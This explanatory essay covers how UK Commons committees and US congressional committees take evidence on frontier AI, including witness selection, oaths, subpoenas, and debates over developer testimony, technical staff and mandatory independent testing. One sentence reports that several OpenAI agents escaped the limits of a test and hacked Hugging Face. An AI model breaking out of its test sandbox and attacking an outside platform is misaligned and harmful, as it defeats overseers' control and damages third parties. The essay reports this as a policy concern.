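# How legislative committees gather technical evidence on AI and where it goes wrong

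## How committees in London and Washington take evidence

Legislative committees are groups of lawmakers who examine one subject or one government department on behalf of a legislature. In the UK Parliament and the US Congress, they are the main place where elected politicians question outsiders on the record, and many of those outsiders now testify about artificial intelligence. Committees have no laboratories of their own, so members learn what an AI system can do from witnesses, written submissions, advisers, company documents and, increasingly, tests run by others. Procedure matters because it determines who speaks, for how long, and what happens to a witness who lies or fails to appear.

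The hardest subject these committees take up is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering questions about biology and drafting a letter. A model that counts as frontier AI one year may not the next. Matt Clifford represented the British prime minister at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The following week he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry that the meaning of frontier AI had been contentious until the 28 countries at the summit signed a shared statement.

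### An inquiry in the Commons

A select committee is a cross-party group of parliamentarians. In the Commons, other MPs elect its chair. Committees can decide how they work, but most inquiries follow the stages described in the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), a handbook for witnesses.

The committee picks a topic and publishes its terms of reference (the questions it hopes to answer) with a call for written evidence. Anyone may reply, and staff may also ask particular people to contribute. Most submissions are published online under the author's name, and members use them to draft questions for later witnesses. Classified or commercially confidential material typically stays unpublished, which is awkward for an inquiry into frontier AI because much of the revealing detail is classified or confidential.

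The chair and members choose witnesses with help from the clerks, the permanent officials who run a committee's business. They look for submissions they want to hear more about and for gaps in the evidence. No political party is entitled to a set share of the witnesses. An organisation usually decides who will represent it, though a committee may ask for a particular person or post holder. An AI developer invited to discuss safety testing can therefore send somebody from its policy team instead of the engineer who ran the tests. Committees can also appoint specialist advisers, outside experts who help during an inquiry.

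Witnesses give oral evidence in panels, in public sessions that usually last up to two hours and may include two or more panels. A few days beforehand, the clerks brief each witness and give an informal idea of the likely questions. There are no slides and, as a rule, no opening statements; the chair introduces the panel and MPs start asking questions. A witness who agrees with the previous speaker is supposed to say so briefly. A witness who can't answer a question can offer to write in afterwards, and the committee normally publishes the letter as further written evidence.

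The committee then agrees a report. Chairs generally try to get every member to support it because a unanimous report tends to carry more weight, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The government does not have to follow the report's recommendations, but it has undertaken to reply within two months where possible. UK Parliament guidance also allows it to ask the committee to agree to a longer wait. The inquiry itself has no fixed length.

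Parts of this may change. In September 2026 the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons select committees, opened a review of what the committees are for, titled *Purpose, policy, pounds and pressures* (2026). Its questions include whether standard working practices need to change and whether parliamentary privilege gives members of the public enough assurance to testify freely. This privilege prevents anyone from using formal evidence to a committee as the basis for a civil or criminal case against the person who gave it. The review was still taking submissions at the end of November.

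### A hearing in Congress

In Congress, the majority party chairs the committees and picks most of the witnesses for their hearings. Under House rules, a committee's minority members may call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if most of them ask before it ends. *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes this rule. Some committees treat the right as satisfied once the chair has let the minority call one witness. The printed record of the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), a subcommittee hearing on the future of AI, lists three witnesses and labels one, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, "Minority Witness".

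Witnesses file written statements in advance, often a day or two before the hearing. Those from outside government also submit a curriculum vitae and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*. They must disclose federal grants and contracts, and money from foreign governments, received in the past 36 months and related to the subject of the hearing. They must also declare whether they are a director, officer, adviser or other fiduciary of an organisation with an interest in that subject. The rule mostly does not cover private money. For example, a think-tank scholar need not disclose an AI developer's donations to the think tank unless the scholar holds one of these positions with the developer.

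At a hearing, the chair and the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) usually make opening statements, and each witness then has about five minutes to summarise their written testimony, which is often more detailed. At the September 2025 hearing, a light on the table turned yellow at four minutes and red at five. The House Science Committee's *Innovation at Work* (2026) page for its hearing of 1 December 2026 includes a background paper for members and full statements from all four witnesses, including the mathematician Terence Tao.

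Questioning follows, normally alternating between the parties. House rules guarantee each member who wants it five minutes with each witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). When the House Science Committee held its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) hearing in June 2023, it had 39 members and called five witnesses. Full use of the rule would have taken 39 × 5 × 5 = 975 minutes, or more than sixteen hours. Members normally take only one five-minute turn with the whole panel, which would still add up to 195 minutes if every member attended.

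If a question takes thirty seconds and an answer takes a minute, a member can ask one witness a question and two follow-ups in a five-minute turn. If the member spends the first minute on a statement, there is time for only one follow-up. A member who wants to hear from all five witnesses has sixty seconds for each, including the question, and cannot follow up. The next turn goes to someone from the other party, who may well want to ask about something else.

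Commons committees don't limit each member to five minutes of questions, as committees in Congress do. At Clifford's session with the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, eight MPs put 103 numbered questions to two witnesses. One of them, Aaron Bell, asked Clifford four questions in a row about China and a new agreement on testing models before release. Clifford began by saying that there had been no disagreement with China about this. By his fourth answer, he had said that China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime and explained why. The exchange runs to about 800 words, or a little over five minutes at an ordinary speaking pace, so an American member would have spent an entire turn on it and been cut off near the end.

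The House has remedies. A chair may allow a second round, and a committee can adopt a rule or motion that gives chosen members up to an hour of extended questioning, which must be split equally between the parties. Thirty minutes a side would allow twenty exchanges at the pace above. Committees can also let their staff question a witness for up to an hour in total. More often, members send witnesses written questions for the record after the hearing. The printed volume of the June 2023 hearing includes more than twenty pages of replies from four of the five witnesses. Written replies can be more careful than spoken ones, but a company's lawyers have time to review them, and members cannot interrupt an answer they dislike.

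### Attendance, oaths and false statements

Almost all select committees can "send for persons, papers and records" and require witnesses to answer, but in practice they invite people and seldom order them to attend. According to White's *In contempt?*, the power applies only to people within the UK and does not cover ministers or members of either House. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States, so committees usually cannot compel their chief executives to give evidence.

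A witness who refuses to appear faces a slow process and mild penalties. The committee can ask the whole House to order the witness to attend, and if the witness still refuses, the House can find them in contempt and admonish them. Parliament can in theory fine or imprison people, but the Commons last fined anyone in 1666 and last imprisoned anyone in 1880, and lawyers doubt that it could do either today. Jones and Ludlam's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal* describes the case of Dominic Cummings, the former director of the Vote Leave campaign, who refused to appear before a Commons committee on disinformation. The House admonished him in April 2019. Less than four months later he was the prime minister's chief adviser, with a parliamentary pass. In October 2026 he accepted an invitation to give evidence to the House of Lords Constitution Committee for its inquiry *The UK's constitutional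 safeguards* (2026).

In a session that UK Parliament published in October 2021, a committee chair said lawyers tell wealthy clients that the Commons cannot force them to attend, so they should weigh the reputational damage of attending against that of staying away. The legal commentator Joshua Rozenberg replied that he thought the advice was correct. In 2022 the Privileges Committee proposed making it a crime to ignore a summons, and its chair, Chris Bryant, complained that a growing number of "the rich and powerful" were resisting committees. No government has taken up the proposal.

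Most people attend anyway, because a refusal makes news, but they may not answer the questions. In January 2025 a representative of the fashion retailer Shein attended a Commons session on labour rights and answered so little that the chair, Liam Byrne, told the company its conduct had bordered on contempt. As Jones and Ludlam point out, the only penalty an evasive witness risks is damage to their reputation.

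Congress is stronger here because its committees can issue subpoenas, legal orders to appear or hand over documents, and they routinely use them against private citizens and companies. In practice the majority party controls that power, so a worried minority cannot simply demand a developer's test results. Congress itself has sometimes found subpoenas and court action relatively slow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Testimony Requirements*. A year's delay matters more in an inquiry into frontier AI than in most others, because the company may have replaced a model by the time the documents describing it arrive.

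Neither legislature swears in every witness. The UK's *Parliamentary Witnesses Oaths Act 1871* allows any Commons committee to administer an oath, but by custom committees reserve it for judicial or other special inquiries. *Evidence under oath, perjury and parliamentary privilege* (Horne, 2015) gives two examples from the Parliament of 2010 to 2015: an inquiry into child sexual exploitation in Rotherham and the questioning of the tax authority's top lawyer. Most House committees in Washington also use the oath rarely, mainly in investigations, but a few swear in every witness. The House Oversight Committee swore in all three witnesses at a September 2025 hearing that was a fairly ordinary discussion of AI policy.

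A witness who lies to a committee under oath risks prosecution for perjury in both London and Washington. In Britain the maximum penalty under the Perjury Act 1911 is seven years' penal servitude, an old form of imprisonment, though as of 2015 Horne knew of no record of any parliamentary witness punished under the Act. An unsworn British witness who misleads a committee commits only a contempt, which the House may take years to deal with. The Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them?* describes how, in May 2012, the Commons referred allegations that three witnesses had misled its Culture, Media and Sport Committee, and admonished two of them in October 2016.

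### Why frontier AI strains the procedure

These methods work tolerably well when the facts already exist outside the company under scrutiny, in accounts, inspections or court papers. But a handful of firms hold the central facts about frontier AI. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that OpenAI finished building GPT-4, then its most powerful model, in the summer of 2022 and spent the next six months testing it, largely in-house with a few outside contractors. That autumn, an MP would have had no reason to know that the most capable AI system in the world existed.

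Clifford argued that private companies cannot adequately test for some national security risks because they do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats. Governments have that knowledge but keep it secret. A developer may therefore not understand the attacks it needs to test for. Officials who do understand them may know little about the model, and could not discuss the attacks in public anyway. A committee can question both at length and still not learn whether the model poses such a risk, even if both answer as fully as they can.

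AI can also advance considerably during an inquiry. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the House Oversight Committee in September 2025 about measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own. METR rates a system by how long its tasks would take a human. Hammond said this length had doubled every four to seven months for six years, and had reached two hours and 17 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-5. Over a year-long inquiry, the length would grow a little over threefold if it doubled every seven months, and eightfold if it doubled every four. Evidence that was accurate at the opening session can therefore be badly out of date by the time the report appears, and the government then has two more months to reply.

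Many of the most important claims are also about systems that nobody has built yet. Hammond told the same hearing that the first superintelligent AI scientists and mathematicians might plausibly arrive by the end of that year. He also cited earlier testimony by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, who expected "transformative AI" as early as the end of 2026. The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, had opened by saying that some experts put human-level AI a few years away and others decades. Oaths and subpoenas do little to settle such a disagreement, because a witness who sincerely makes a bad forecast has not lied, and a subpoena can obtain a company's internal predictions but cannot show whether they are right. According to Clifford, even the developers cannot say before they build a model what it will be able to do.

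## Four views of what lawmakers should rely on

If even developers cannot predict what a model will do, it matters a great deal whose account of it lawmakers believe once it exists. Suppose a company tells a committee that its newest model gives a novice no real help in making a dangerous virus. Members could question the company's scientists closely, ideally alongside a competitor's scientists. They could ask people outside the industry, some of whom would say the committee was asking about the wrong danger. They could give the company's test report to a biologist on the legislature's own staff. Or they could accept no one's account, demand the raw results and have an independent body repeat the tests.

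Each of these approaches has serious advocates, few of whom would rule out the others. They disagree mainly about what goes wrong when a committee listens to an AI company.

### Keep developers at the centre

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued for relying on developers. "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible," he told NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023, as quoted in Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?* He added that there was no one in government "who could get it right". *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that he worried officials would make early rules too restrictive and preferred that the main companies agree not to race each other to the bottom.

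Schmidt was talking about who should set limits on AI, which is a bigger claim than saying who should explain it. A lawmaker can believe that companies should never write their own rules and still accept his premise that the companies have the knowledge. Developers see the training data, the internal tests and the models that are months from release, while almost everyone else sees only the product. Even a brilliant outsider could have told MPs little about GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a milder version of the same point to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023, writing that the company was working with policymakers around the world "to help them understand our tools", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023).

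One obvious worry is that these experts are also selling something. In a talk reported by MIT Sloan, Schmidt himself wondered how anyone could get chief executives to agree on rules when they are, "independent of what they say, driven by revenue". People who want developers at the centre mostly accept this, but reply that if a company distorts the truth, someone else in the room who understands the technology can say so.

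Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried to build a process on that idea. In a June 2023 speech, he complained that Congress could not get AI policy right by having each member ask questions for five minutes at a time on different issues (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*). He proposed a series of "AI Insight Forums", where developers, scientists, workers, advocates and some sceptics would debate the main problems. He also said experts weren't sure which questions policymakers should be asking. That is a decent reason to let experts argue with one another, since a hearing depends on members knowing what to ask. After the first forum, he said the participants had talked to each other "unvarnished" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*).

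In the same June speech, Schumer said companies might not adopt safeguards on their own, especially if their competitors did not have to. He thought legislators needed the developers' knowledge to write rules for them.

The UK Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee used a tougher version of this method on 13 October 2026, when it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. MPs then immediately put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, as *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes. The companies had to respond to evidence from people who had worked inside two of them, which is harder than answering a politician's questions.

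Competitors can also expose some misleading claims, because they have the expertise to spot them and a motive to point them out. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, want different rules than developers of closed models do. But competitors share some interests. If every company on a panel wants to avoid liability for harm its models cause, none has much reason to make the case for liability.

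Some developers now want outsiders to check their models as well. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. Committees would then have test results to read, but from an organisation that the industry had helped to design.

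### Widen the witness list

Sarah Myers West thinks Schmidt's premise helps the companies politically. West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies. Commenting on Altman's friendly Senate hearing in May 2023, she said executives like Schmidt were encouraging the belief that AI is too difficult for Congress to grasp. In remarks republished by the institute, she called this "a convenient narrative" because it moves accountability from elected officials to the industry that benefits. Members of Congress legislate on medicines and aircraft without being able to design either, but if they come to believe that AI is different, they will defer to whoever claims to understand it.

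West also thought the warm mood reflected how well the industry's private meetings had worked. The night before the hearing, Altman had discussed AI over dinner with dozens of House members, according to a CNBC report that Newsio reposted. AI experts told CNBC that learning about the technology from a leading executive could unduly influence the rules lawmakers chose. Axios' *AI leaders* (2023) also reported that critics wanted Congress to consult far beyond the industry it meant to regulate.

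On this view, whoever speaks first and most often decides what the discussion is about, even if no one lies. If members ask four developers how they stop their models from helping terrorists, all four may answer honestly. The members will learn something about filters and refusals, but nothing about whether the companies should be training such models at all or how the models are affecting people's jobs. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, argues that in the Senate's early AI hearings the industry's stories about the technology took the place of evidence, and that senators adopted them.

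The theory behind this concern is regulatory capture, in which those who make or enforce rules serve the interests of the industry they oversee. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI has all of these features. But the article warns lawmakers against rushing to regulate, so people who want fewer rules can use its argument as easily as people who want more.

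Schumer's forums drew this criticism. Of the 22 people reportedly attending the first one, 13 were technology chief executives. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who directs Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility, said in The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* that the first forum would set the tone and showed whose voices Congress took more seriously. On this view, adding a few critics to a group made up mostly of executives does not correct the executives' bias and may make the result look more balanced than it is.

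In Britain, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned in February 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, as SCL, a technology law society, reported. The peers saw open and closed developers competing, each side seeking favourable rules. They wanted new governance and transparency measures in the responsible department and in the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI), according to the law firm Burges Salmon. This suggests they thought industry might come to influence the government's own testers.

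Committees cannot always easily tell who counts as industry. Matt Clifford gave evidence to MPs in 2023 as the prime minister's representative. By September 2026 Anthropic had appointed him to a global lobbying role, and he intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. In her letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee that had questioned him, told the AI minister that this was a clear conflict of interest. His new job does not show that his 2023 evidence was wrong, but a committee that tries to balance its panels by employer can only consider where witnesses work when they give evidence.

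The most serious difficulty for this view is that outsiders may have less to tell lawmakers. A union official or a law professor can explain how AI affects people who had no part in building it, and can challenge a company's claims about its good intentions, but neither is likely to know whether an unreleased model can design a virus. Outsiders also have interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, points out that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and many others. They too might try to shape the rules in their favor, and might slant their evidence to do so.

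A "wider" range of witnesses can also mean quite different people. West said that frightening talk about future harms can distract from harms AI is already causing. A safety researcher who fears losing control of a frontier model would also count as a critic of the industry, but would give a committee nearly the opposite advice about where to spend its time.

### Hire technical staff

Advocates of in-house staff think lawmakers go wrong mainly because neither they nor their staff can judge what witnesses tell them. Even with a perfectly balanced panel, a member needs some expertise to tell who is right when one expert says a model is dangerous and another says it is not.

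In Washington this argument centres on the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science and technology until Congress defunded it in 1995. On 29 October 2026 five members of the House, including one Republican, introduced a bill to create a successor, the Congressional Office of Technology. The lead sponsor, Mark Takano, said Congress could not go on "flying blind into the future". Another sponsor, Sean Casten, said in Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) that he was confident he could evaluate energy technologies but could not claim the same expertise in cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. Electing more scientists would therefore not be enough, because nobody is an expert in everything that reaches Congress.

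Unlike a witness, permanent staff can also prepare a member for a five-minute turn to ask questions, notice when an answer contradicts last year's, and read a two-hundred-page safety report. The bill would require the new office to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026).

Some supporters share West's fear of industry influence. Moran (2026) argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that the old office gave lawmakers a good source of information besides the industry. Moran adds that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every one and a half members of Congress, or roughly 350 lobbyists. Kate Kohn says in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) that lawmakers should not have to rely on a salesman's summary. She describes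 a draft bill that lobbyists for AI companies have been taking around Congress. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. An engineer on the staff would probably ask how anyone could show, before release, that such a harm was imminent, while a member reading the clause might think the numbers sound reasonable.

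The case against a new office is that Congress already has people who do this work. Will notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Research Service have filled the gaps left by the OTA. The bill requires the new office to coordinate with both to avoid duplicating their work. Similar bills failed to advance in earlier Congresses. This one sets no budget, although the most recent request was for $6 million. If each specialist cost $200,000 a year, that would pay for thirty people to cover every technology Congress deals with. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether giving the money to the two existing bodies would be simpler.

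An opinion article in The Washington Times (2024) accepts that Congress lacks the knowledge to manage new technologies in detail. It concludes that legislators should recognise this, proceed with caution and do less, whereas advocates of a new office think Congress can fix its lack of knowledge.

Supporters have worries too. One is that an office is useless if members do not bring it their questions, as the title of another piece published by the Federation of American Scientists, *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), suggests. The bill also allows the office to borrow scientists and engineers from universities, research groups and industry for up to a year. This would quickly bring in people who understand frontier models, but some would expect to return to the companies whose claims they had been checking. A company can also refuse to show its results to a congressional expert, just as it can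 to anyone else, unless a committee is willing to compel it.

### Compel disclosure and test the models

The most demanding view is that testimony of any kind is weak evidence about frontier AI. Witnesses can share only what they know and are willing to say. Developers know more than outsiders but have reasons to keep quiet, and they may not have discovered everything their models can do. To check the company's virus claim, lawmakers would need to obtain the test records and then have the tests run again.

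*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the fullest argument for making companies produce evidence. Politicians often say they will regulate once the evidence is in, but they may wait indefinitely if no one has to produce it. The paper therefore argues that the first aim of regulation should be to generate evidence. Governments could require developers to assess the risks of their frontier systems, document their computing power, and have an independent third party carry out an assessment and report on its access, methods and findings. Lawmakers could support these rules without agreeing on which risks are real. Members who disagree about the danger of bioweapons, for example, could vote for the same disclosure rule.

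This view partly shares Schmidt's premise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises policymakers to trust expertise but verify claims through third-party evaluation. Its example is the energy industry, which documented the risks of climate change internally. The companies were well informed, but the report argues that their history shows why independent assessment is needed to avoid conflicts of interest. California has since passed a transparency law for frontier developers, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve colleagues, 2026) argues that how the state implements it will matter across the United States and abroad.

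Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, makes a similar case. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, he calls the companies' voluntary commitments a start but says real safety requires enforceable standards and independent oversight. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would put independent examiners inside the companies. It notes that the Pentagon stations its own staff in weapons factories to check how contractors build things before anything misfires. Outside researchers, by contrast, usually examine an AI developer's work only after something has gone wrong.

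British committees have been moving the same way. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In a September letter, Onwurah asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the hack. In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked whether companies should be able to decide for themselves which models are powerful enough to need independent testing. Its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents.

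The government disagrees about the remedy. In December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and he warned that Britain could lose access to the technology if it regulated alone. By this argument, even extremely informative tests might not be worth requiring in a medium-sized country if companies responded by withholding their models. The argument is weaker in the United States, since American developers could hardly withhold their models from their own country.

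Two other objections concern the value of the tests. West, who agrees that companies need watching, was disappointed by the emphasis on audits in Schumer's plans. In the AI Now Institute's *Big Tech Moves Fast DC Doesn't*, she says audits leave under-resourced third parties to police companies worth many billions, and calls this "a fairly weak foundation". The tests may also lag behind the models. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing systems. If a model passes a poor test, a committee that trusts the result could be worse off than one that knows it has only the company's word.

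### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much power a private company should have, but much of it is about facts.

One open question is whether the choice of witnesses changes what lawmakers believe. The case for a wider witness list depends on the answer being yes, as does the hope that rival witnesses will correct a developer's bias. But chairs may pick witnesses who already agree with them. If so, a lopsided panel reflects what members think, and a more balanced one would change the hearing transcript but not their views. An analyst who writes for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, testified at three House hearings on AI between April and June 2025. He may have persuaded the committees, or they may have invited him because they liked his views.

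The case for in-house expertise depends on lawmakers' errors coming from ignorance, because staff can correct a member who is mistaken but have little to offer one who would rather not know. Common Dreams' *Mainstream Media Gives Congress an Unearned Redemption Arc on AI* (2023) rejects the idea that well-meaning politicians are struggling to understand AI. It says that many of those weighing in on regulation own shares in big technology companies and so have a strong incentive not to rein AI in. Senator Dick Durbin gave a less sinister explanation in Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve*, saying that Congress takes too much time and is reluctant to gather the resources for something this challenging. Mistakes caused by ignorance should fall on both sides of an argument and mostly disappear once someone explains the facts, while mistakes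 caused by incentives should favor one side and persist after correction.

The case for keeping developers at the centre depends on their accounts of themselves being roughly accurate, or at least wrong in ways that questioning can reveal. *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* reports that David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told senators he saw a disconnect between chief executives who call for regulation and lobbyists who arrive to kill or weaken the bills. A good questioner may catch a false statement, and a former employee may supply what a selective one left out, but neither is much help if the company is sincerely mistaken about its own model.

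The remaining question is whether compulsion and testing reveal things that hearings miss. If subpoenaed files mostly repeat what companies have already published, and independent tests mostly confirm the companies' own, Reynolds is right to ask whether they are worth the effort. One could also prove more useful than the other. Documents show what a company knew and when, so they are most useful if it has been hiding something. A test can uncover an ability that the company never noticed, but only if the testers think to look for it.

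## Who is called to testify, and what follows from the choice

### Six Senate hearings on AI

People who want committees to hear from more outsiders usually believe that industry dominates the hearings and that members absorb what it tells them. Leach argues for both claims in her study of the six "Oversight of AI" hearings, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. The hearings had 21 witnesses and produced 15 hours of recorded testimony.

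She first sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then searched the testimony for recurring ideas, marking passages of one to six lines. She found three: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values and in competition with China. Company witnesses voiced all three, and senators repeated them, sometimes without the original caveats.

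How far industry dominated depends on whom you count. Leach writes in the text that ten of the sixteen participants (62.5%) represented industry. But her methods section and appendix both give 21 witnesses, and the appendix labels each one, which makes a recount possible.

| Who counts as the technology industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Only those labelled as industry and nothing else | 8 | 38% |
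| Also two academics with an industry label (Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio) | 10 | 48% |
| Also an ethics researcher at the start-up Hugging Face (Margaret Mitchell) | 11 | 52% |
| Also two people labelled as formerly industry (Helen Toner, William Saunders) | 13 | 62% |
| Also David Evan Harris, who once worked at Meta but lacks the label | 14 | 67% |

The count reaches 62% only because it includes some of the industry's best-known critics. Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Saunders had left OpenAI and appeared at a hearing on insiders' perspectives. The eight witnesses in the first row were also a mixed group. Three ran small companies and testified about election deepfakes, and only Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic led companies whose main business was frontier AI. Adding three media executives would bring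 the commercial total to 17 of 21, but the executives came to discuss the future of journalism, and many publishers were angry with AI developers for using their articles without permission.

"Industry" is too broad a category to show whose opinions the senators heard. According to the list, no union, civil rights group or federal agency had a witness at any of the six hearings.

The claim that senators took their ideas from companies is harder to support, because in some of Leach's examples the senator spoke before the company witness. She quotes William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, saying that the AI genie is already out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker said it at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally at the third, in September. Senator Chris Coons also raised concerns at the first hearing about Chinese AI that reinforces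 Communist Party values, long before the chief executive of DeepMedia warned the fifth hearing against copying China's approach. The senators may have picked up these ideas from companies elsewhere, but not from that testimony.

The examples about benefits fit her argument better. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, and Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, mentioned both at the second. But the largest claim about benefits came from an academic. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had also signed the pause letter, valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

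Her method made these ideas easier to find because she was looking for visions of technological progress and industry's framing of the public interest. Someone looking for signs of distrust might also have found plenty.

A study of transcripts can't show that testimony changed a senator's mind, because transcripts don't record what he believed beforehand, what lobbyists had told him, or what he would have said after hearing other witnesses. The second hearing comes closest to a test because two of its three witnesses, Bengio and Russell, had signed the pause letter. Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause but said he didn't think one would happen. Leach takes this as evidence that Blumenthal had accepted the idea of inevitability, but the senator may simply have been making a political forecast, which proved correct.

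State governments offer a rough comparison. Migineishvili (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed the reports of 18 state-level AI committees and found that they emphasised benefits more than risks across sectors. Companies may have influenced many of the committees, or politicians may like talking about benefits whoever is testifying. I would guess both are true, but neither study can separate the two explanations.

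### Six decades of witnesses

Judging whether the AI hearings were unusual requires knowing who normally testifies. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You assembled records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018, and sorted the witnesses into 18 types by employer or organisation. Federal officials were the largest group, at 25%. State and local officials made up 11%, think tanks and universities 8%, and labour unions 2%. Corporations made up 9%, or 17% with trade associations and farm groups included.

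Even on the narrowest count, companies had more than twice their usual share of the witnesses at the six AI hearings. Seven of the 21 witnesses had an academic label, about four times the normal share for think tanks and universities. No federal officials testified, though they normally fill a quarter of the seats. This is a tiny sample to set against six decades of hearings on every subject, but it suggests that critics who compare companies with civil society may be overlooking the biggest gap, the absence of federal officials.

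The absence of officials matters because they tend to give committees more analysis. Using House transcripts from 1997 onwards, Ban and colleagues measured the share of each witness's testimony made up of words associated with analysis. Federal officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious groups lowest. The gap is modest. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official would use around 32 more of these words than a private citizen. The measure also does not distinguish good analysis from bad, so a witness who gave a confident but worthless estimate could score well.

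The chair's purpose for a hearing also affects who gets invited. Committees exploring a subject call relatively more officials, researchers and corporations, while those considering a specific bill turn to unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose support or opposition will affect the bill's chances. The early AI hearings were mostly exploratory, so some of their tilt towards companies and professors reflects how Congress approaches any new subject.

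When the president's party does not control the House, the share of federal officials among witnesses at its legislative hearings falls by 2.6 percentage points, while the share from think tanks and universities rises by two points, or about a fifth of its usual level. Ban and colleagues found that the fall in officials was concentrated in subjects the president had made a priority. Chairs apparently give up some expertise to limit a rival administration's chances to make its case.

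After Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the two House committees that had relied on it most cut the share of researchers among their witnesses by at least 24%, compared with other committees. The office's staff had helped committees sort through competing experts, and without that help the committees may have struggled to decide whom to call.

All this evidence concerns who gets invited, and it makes any link between panels and votes hard to interpret, because a chair who votes as his witnesses advised may have chosen them for that advice. In *Hearings on the Hill*, the same political scientists, Ban, Park and You, argue that party rivalry affects what legislators learn and whom they ask, especially when either side could soon win power.

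### The 2025 hearings on state AI laws

A clear recent example is the debate over whether Congress should override state AI laws. On 21 May 2025, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee heard four witnesses on the subject (Hendrix 2025, *Transcript*). Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute supported a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, preferred a national framework to a patchwork of state policies. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute opposed the moratorium.

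The full committee had already approved the moratorium a week earlier, so the four witnesses' testimony could not have informed its vote. Members also had more balanced advice from the House's bipartisan AI task force, which, as a Democratic member pointed out, had described both benefits and drawbacks of overriding state laws and had recommended a study. Republicans on the committee had passed the moratorium despite that advice.

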